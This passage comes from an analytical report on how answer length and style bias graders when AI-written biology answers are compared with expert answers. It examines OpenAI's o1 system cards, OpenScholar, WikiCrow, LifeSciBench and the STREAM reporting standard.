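Evaluators can reduce the error by counting the distinct correct points in each answer and adding the difference between the two counts to the regression as a second term. The coefficient γ then measures only the effect of extra words that don't add points. Subtracting only the length term from the log-odds keeps the credit for completeness. If counting the points reduced γ from 1.2 to 0.4, the adjusted win rate would be 69% instead of 61%. Someone who hasn't seen the scores has to do the counting, and the count misses content that isn't a separate point, such as a well-explained reason.

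If nobody has counted the points, the raw and adjusted rates can serve as rough limits. The true rate is near 72% if the model deserved all the credit it got for length, and near 61% if it deserved none. The lower limit is only as accurate as the estimate of γ.

### One model for graders, questions and length

Graders differ in how much they like long answers, and a few enthusiasts can drive an average. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute that estimates such differences together with the main result. They designed it to check automated graders, but it treats human graders in the same way. Adapted to a comparison between AI and experts, it would look like this:

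log-odds that the AI-written answer wins = β + grader effect + question effect + (γ + grader's own length effect) × z.

The grader effect accounts for graders who consistently favor one source. The question effect accounts for topics on which the model does unusually well or badly. The last term lets each grader's length preference vary around the group average, γ. Dubois and colleagues use the plain difference in length instead of z, and they demonstrate question effects on scores, not pairwise choices.

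The model is hierarchical, meaning that it assumes the graders' individual preferences come from a common distribution. This pulls the estimate for a grader who judged only a few pairs toward the group average. If a grader's own data give an estimated length coefficient of 3.0 with a standard error of 1.5, while the group averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model's estimate for that grader is about 1.4. The estimate for someone with hundreds of judgments would stay much closer to their own figure.

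The same approach works for rubric scores. Each score from 1 to 10 then covers a range on a continuous scale, and the model estimates where each range begins, so the step from 5 to 6 can differ in size from the step from 9 to 10.

The statistical model can also explain why graders disagree. In one example, a standard measure suggested very poor agreement, mostly because the human graders scored consistently higher than the automated ones. Agreement rose substantially once the model removed that shift. A biology panel with one harsh grader could look unreliable for the same reason.

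All the examples by Dubois and colleagues use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large the effects are among real graders. If z never varies, the framework can't estimate γ any more than the simpler regression can, and its Bayesian model will mostly return the range that the analyst assumed beforehand.

### Rankings of models and comparisons with experts

Adjusting for length does not always change a ranking much. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had AI models give free-text answers to questions from five benchmarks with known answers. Other AI models then judged pairs of responses without seeing the correct answers. On four of the five benchmarks, the ranking from these judgments closely matched the ranking by accuracy, with only 6–9% of model pairs in the wrong order. Correcting for length, headings, bold type and lists barely changed the rankings,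 even though both responses were right or both wrong in almost 58% of response pairs.

Added length sometimes made a response less likely to be preferred. Some models repeat themselves after giving their final answer. When Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one response, an AI judge's preference for it fell from 65% to 29%. The effect nearly disappeared when exactly one response was correct.

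People comparing AI-written with expert-written answers may behave differently from the judges in this experiment, which were AI models. Each task also had a definite answer that could settle the choice, and Remeli and Hardt state that they didn't test open-ended questions. Two explanations of a failed miniprep are often both partly right, so presentation can have more influence on which one a grader prefers. Adjusting for length and formatting did change the model rankings based on human votes on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

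A stable ranking is also weak evidence of how models compare with people. If every model writes long answers, they all get a similar bonus, which cancels out when they are compared with one another but not when they are compared with experts who write short answers. Remeli and Hardt note that style may affect absolute results more than rankings. For example, suppose three models beat the experts in 72%, 65% and 58% of comparisons, with the same lengths and the same γ of 1.2 as before. At equal length, their win rates would be 61%, 53% and 46%, so their order would stay the same, but the third model would lose to the experts more often than it won.

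## How published biology comparisons handled style

Adjusting a win rate for length requires knowing how long the answers were, and published biology comparisons don't always include that information. A reader can check whether the researchers reported the lengths, normalized the style of both sources, collected graders' guesses about each answer's source, and either adjusted the results for length or tested whether they held at equal length.

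### OpenAI's o1 comparisons

OpenAI (2024) compared its models with experts in the system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, a safety report released with the models in September. Forty-four biology experts made 5,575 comparisons, each between a model's answer and an expert's answer to a long question about laboratory work. They judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to understand and which procedure would be easier to carry out. OpenAI (2024) repeated the comparison in December for the full o1 model, with 46 experts. The table shows how often each model beat the experts.

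| Model | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| o1 | 75% | 69% | 80% |

These figures are out of date because the models are two years old, but they show how much a reader needs to know to interpret a win rate. All four rows describe research versions without the safety training that OpenAI gives to released models. The 5,575 comparisons also include versions with that training, but OpenAI published no overall win rates for those versions because they consistently refused some of the questions.

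OpenAI drew each expert answer at random from the three highest-scoring ones that experts with internet access had written for an earlier evaluation of GPT-4o. To win, a model therefore had to beat one of the best available answers rather than a typical one. But graders probably saw the same expert answers many times. If there had been 50 questions, for example, each of the 150 expert answers would have appeared in about 37 of the 5,575 comparisons. The average grader made about 127 comparisons and could have recognized some expert answers from earlier pairs, whatever their style.

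OpenAI's only statement about style is that the expert answers were "appropriately formatted to control for stylistic differences". It doesn't explain what the formatting involved, who did it or whether anyone checked that the biological content was unchanged, and it doesn't mention formatting any other answers. If an editor fixed only the layout, the wording would have stayed mostly the same. If a model reworded the experts' text, its style would have influenced only those answers.

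The section on these comparisons doesn't report answer lengths, graders' guesses about the source of each answer, margins of error or how ties were counted. It also doesn't state whether graders knew which answer came from the model, though the attempt to control style suggests they weren't told. The December card repeats the formatting clause word for word and adds no detail.

### What the o1 win rates can support

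Chance probably doesn't explain o1-preview's lead. If OpenAI had divided the comparisons evenly among the five model versions, each would have had about 1,115. With a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same grader, the margin of error on 72.4% would be about 5 percentage points. Repeated questions would widen it somewhat.

Graders found o1-mini's answers about as easy to understand as the experts', but preferred o1-mini's almost 80% of the time for ease of execution. This difference also rules out the simplest kind of bias, in which graders choose a favorite, or the longer answer, and give it all three votes. Style can still affect each criterion differently. For example, a long list of numbered steps may look easy to follow at the bench but be tiring to read.

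Without the lengths, a reader can only work out how strong a length preference would have to be to produce the result. In the regression described earlier, o1-preview's 72.4% for accuracy drops to 50% at equal length if

γz = ln(0.724 / 0.276) = 0.964.

If γ is 1.2, as in the earlier example, length could explain the whole lead only if the model's answers were about nine times as long as the experts', which is hard to believe. If γ is 2.4, graders choose an answer twice as long as an otherwise equal one 69% of the time. The model's answers would then need to be only 2.3 times as long as the experts', which is close to the ratio in the Hannover study. Length could therefore explain all of o1-preview's lead only if these biologists strongly preferred longer answers, but a milder preference could explain part of it.

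The improvement over GPT-4o is easier to interpret because both models were compared with the same pool of expert answers, so any effect of formatting on those answers applied to both. On accuracy, o1-preview's win rate against the experts was 21 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. But OpenAI also reports in the card that outside testers found o1-preview more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields because its answers were more detailed, so the extra detail could account for some of the difference.

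Other results in the December card don't fit well with the win rates from the pairwise comparisons, where even GPT-4o was competitive with some of the experts' best answers. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty versions of published lab protocols into short-answer questions, which 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of lab experience also answered. Every model, including o1, scored below the median expert's 42%. On BioLP-Bench, another short-answer test of protocol troubleshooting, the best model, o1-preview, scored 36%, against an expert average of 38.4%.

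Style is one possible reason for the mismatch. When a question has a planted error, the grader mainly checks whether the answer fixes it, so polish adds little to the score. In a pairwise comparison, a thorough and fluent answer can win without being right about every detail. But the questions and experts also differed, and the models may have been better at explaining a whole procedure than at finding one mistake in it. They also did better on a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, where they beat the median expert's score (57%) but not the experts' consensus score (80%).

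It is reasonable to conclude that biologists in late 2024 usually preferred o1's answers to good answers by experts, and that the o1 models had improved on GPT-4o. The win rates don't show that the models knew more biology than the experts.

### OpenScholar and its shortened answers

In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) reported how much longer their system's answers were and tested whether length explained its success. OpenScholar searches 45 million scientific papers and writes an answer with citations. Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions and answers in computer science, physics and biomedicine, spending an average of 56 minutes on each. Sixteen experts, including the twelve writers, then compared the human answers with answers from three systems. Nobody graded answers to their own questions.

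| System | Won | Tied | Lost | Organization (of 5) | Coverage (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 4.63 | 4.06 |
| OpenScholar with a small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 3.82 | 4.30 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 4.47 | 4.38 |

The headline figure of 51% for the small version of OpenScholar counts only outright wins. Excluding ties, the model won 58% of the time.

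Win rates rose with coverage rather than organization. GPT-4o without search got the highest ratings for organization but lost most often, while the small model got the lowest and still won more than it lost. Graders also mentioned coverage more often than organization when they explained their choices, in 29% of 59 explanations against 12%.

Answers that cover more are usually longer. OpenScholar's answers were 2.4 times as long as the experts' with GPT-4o and twice as long with the small model. Asai and colleagues therefore picked 50 questions at random and asked GPT-4o to summarize OpenScholar's answers in under 300 words. The summaries were about 333 words long, close to the experts' average. Experts preferred the summaries to the human answers, or rated the two equal, 75% of the time.

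The comparable figure for full-length answers is 76.8%, which counts both wins and ties, as the 75% does. The headline 70% leaves out ties. Removing most of the extra length therefore barely changed the result. This is better evidence than a statistical adjustment for length, because graders read answers that were about as long as the experts'.

Still, 50 questions are too few to rule out a length preference. If each question had one independent judgment, a result of 75% would be consistent with a true rate of about 63% to 87%. With a γ of 1.2, shortening the answers to the experts' length should have lowered the 76.8% to roughly 67%, which is within that range.

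The test also equalized length by summarizing the model's answers but not the experts', which may have favored the model because a summary packs the points of a long answer into fewer words. The shortened answers got a higher coverage rating than the full ones, 4.6 against 4.38. The sample may have happened to suit OpenScholar, or graders may rate coverage higher when an answer is dense and easy to scan. Some graders wrote that both the shortened answers and the human ones needed more detail, so shortening may also have removed useful content.

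It is harder to assess whether graders recognized the system's answers. There is nothing in the main text about whether they knew which answer was the system's, or about any guesses they made. Twelve of the sixteen graders had written answers for the same project, so they knew what a human answer to such a question looked like.

References could also have identified GPT-4o's answers. In a separate check on biomedical questions, about 95% of the papers GPT-4o cited when answering without search did not exist, while OpenScholar cited no invented papers. A grader who looked up an invented paper would have found a serious error and also learned which system wrote the answer. Graders spent an average of five minutes per comparison, so most probably didn't look up many references.

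The main results combine all three fields, with no separate win rate for biomedicine. A biology evaluator can copy the method but can't cite the 70% as a biology result.

### Gene articles and answers from Reddit

Researchers can avoid much of the length problem by having graders judge single statements. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) used an AI system called WikiCrow to write Wikipedia-style articles about 240 human genes that already had proper Wikipedia articles. WikiCrow's articles averaged 1,219 words and Wikipedia's averaged 890, but experts graded 375 individual statements sampled from the paired articles.

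In WikiCrow, 13.5% of statements had a citation that didn't support them, a significantly lower share than in Wikipedia. Only 3.5% had no citation, compared with 13.6% in Wikipedia. Because these are shares of statements, an article doesn't score better just for being longer. However, they don't measure whether an article covers what matters about a gene, and a long article with a low error rate can still contain more errors than a short one.

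Asking WikiCrow to write in Wikipedia's style removed some but not all of the differences before grading began. The lengths of WikiCrow's articles had a standard deviation of 275 words, against 715 for Wikipedia's, so someone who saw whole articles could guess that a very short or very long one came from Wikipedia. Missing citations are a weaker cue. A grader who saw equal numbers of statements from each source and attributed every uncited one to Wikipedia and the rest to WikiCrow would be right only (13.6 + 96.5) / 2 = 55% of the time.

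Comparing WikiCrow with Wikipedia is also different from comparing it with an expert who has an hour to spare. Many people edit Wikipedia articles, some know the subject better than others, and nobody asked them to write the best possible summary for a comparison. The result shows that WikiCrow cited its claims more reliably than existing articles did, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

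In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), researchers hired experts in seven fields to compare answers and explain each choice in a paragraph. The human answers came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The three biologists preferred the model's answer to the human one 53.3% of the time. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

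Across the fields, the explanations showed that experts differed in how they weighed completeness, factual accuracy and other qualities against one another. So two biologists could agree on every fact in a pair of answers and still prefer different ones. The study of papers on a virus and breast cancer, described earlier, avoided this problem by checking long answers point by point.

The biologists also compared pairs of human answers and chose the one with more votes from Reddit users 76.7% of the time, so their taste was fairly close to that of Reddit users. Pairs like these could also have been used to estimate how answer length affected the biologists' choices.

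### LifeSciBench and rubrics that reward breadth

LifeSciBench, OpenAI's newer biology test, can't show whether models beat experts, because it contains no human-written answers. Liu and colleagues had 173 scientists write the tasks and rubrics, and another 453 judge whether the tasks were realistic and useful. The best model, GPT-Rosalind, earned an average of 57.6% of the points.

Unblinding isn't a concern because there is no second source to recognize, but length could still be one. The paper reports neither answer lengths nor an adjustment for them. In one printed example, the question is which one or two targeted therapies look most promising for a patient with cervical cancer. The rubric gives three points for naming each of five drug targets, plus further points for statistics on each. An answer that names only the best two, as requested, gets 6 of the 15 points for naming targets.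 Liu and colleagues say that criteria can also penalize an answer, but every criterion in the printed examples adds points.

Length could also affect the ranking of the models. GPT-Rosalind's biggest gains over GPT-5.5, about 8 or 9 percentage points, were in explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and critiquing evidence. On tasks that required an exact product, such as a DNA sequence, it gained only 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to better scientific judgment. Longer answers would produce a similar pattern, because an extra sentence can earn a point for critique but can't correct a wrong DNA sequence. Publishing the average length of each model's answers would help readers choose between these explanations.

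Liu and colleagues also had experts score a sample of answers to check the automated grading. They list the measures of agreement they used but don't give the values in the text. They advise readers to keep in mind that OpenAI developed the test and three of the five models.

Asai and colleagues are unusually open about how a rubric can favor a style of answer. Their automatic score for computer-science questions gives 40% of its weight to general criteria, including length. They also found that the experts who wrote the rubrics often asked for background that the question didn't strictly require. Models supply background easily, which could give them an advantage over a system that just answers the question.

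### What the STREAM standard asks developers to disclose

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what AI developers should publish about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each.

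Three criteria apply when people grade the answers:

| Subject | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Number of graders and how the developer recruited them |
| Grading process | Content of the instructions, and whether grading was blinded | Graders per answer and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic |

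A developer that compares a model with people also has to describe the human participants, how it recruited them and how it elicited their performance. It has to report their scores with a measure of uncertainty and disclose any important differences between the human and AI tests. The disclosure requirement could cover much of this subject. For example, a developer should disclose if the experts had three minutes and a plain text box while the model had neither limit.

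None of the 28 criteria in McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard mentions answer length, formatting or graders' guesses about the source of an answer. Their example of good reporting includes a statement that graders didn't know whether a model or a person wrote each answer, and that the answers appeared in random order. A developer could write the same about the two miniprep answers in their original form, including the bullets, and get full credit. The standard assesses only how well a developer describes a test, and McCaslin and colleagues say that a badly flawed evaluation can comply.

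STREAM is a useful standard for assessing OpenAI's o1 cards, although they came out before it, so it would be unfair to mark them as failures. In the September card's section on expert comparisons, OpenAI gives the graders' number and qualifications, but not how it recruited them, whether grading was blinded, how many people judged each pair or how often they agreed. Asai and colleagues report more, with one to three graders per comparison and agreement of 0.68, but they also don't state in their main text whether grading was blinded.

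STREAM lets developers withhold hazardous details if an independent body sees them and vouches for the results. The information readers need about style rarely requires this exception, because a median word count for each source, a list of the edits and a table of source guesses contain no hazardous details.

The table applies the four questions to the studies in which scientists wrote competing answers or rubrics. It leaves out the comparisons with Wikipedia and Reddit. The entries for OpenAI cover its sections on expert comparisons, and those for Asai and colleagues cover their main text.

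| Study | Lengths reported | Style normalized on both sides | Source guesses collected | Results adjusted or tested for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1-preview and o1-mini | Not reported | Expert answers formatted, method not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI, o1 | Not reported | Expert answers formatted, method not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Asai and colleagues, OpenScholar | Yes, as ratios of 2.0 and 2.4 | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, with 50 shortened answers |
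| Liu and colleagues, LifeSciBench | Not reported | No human answers | No human answers | Not reported |
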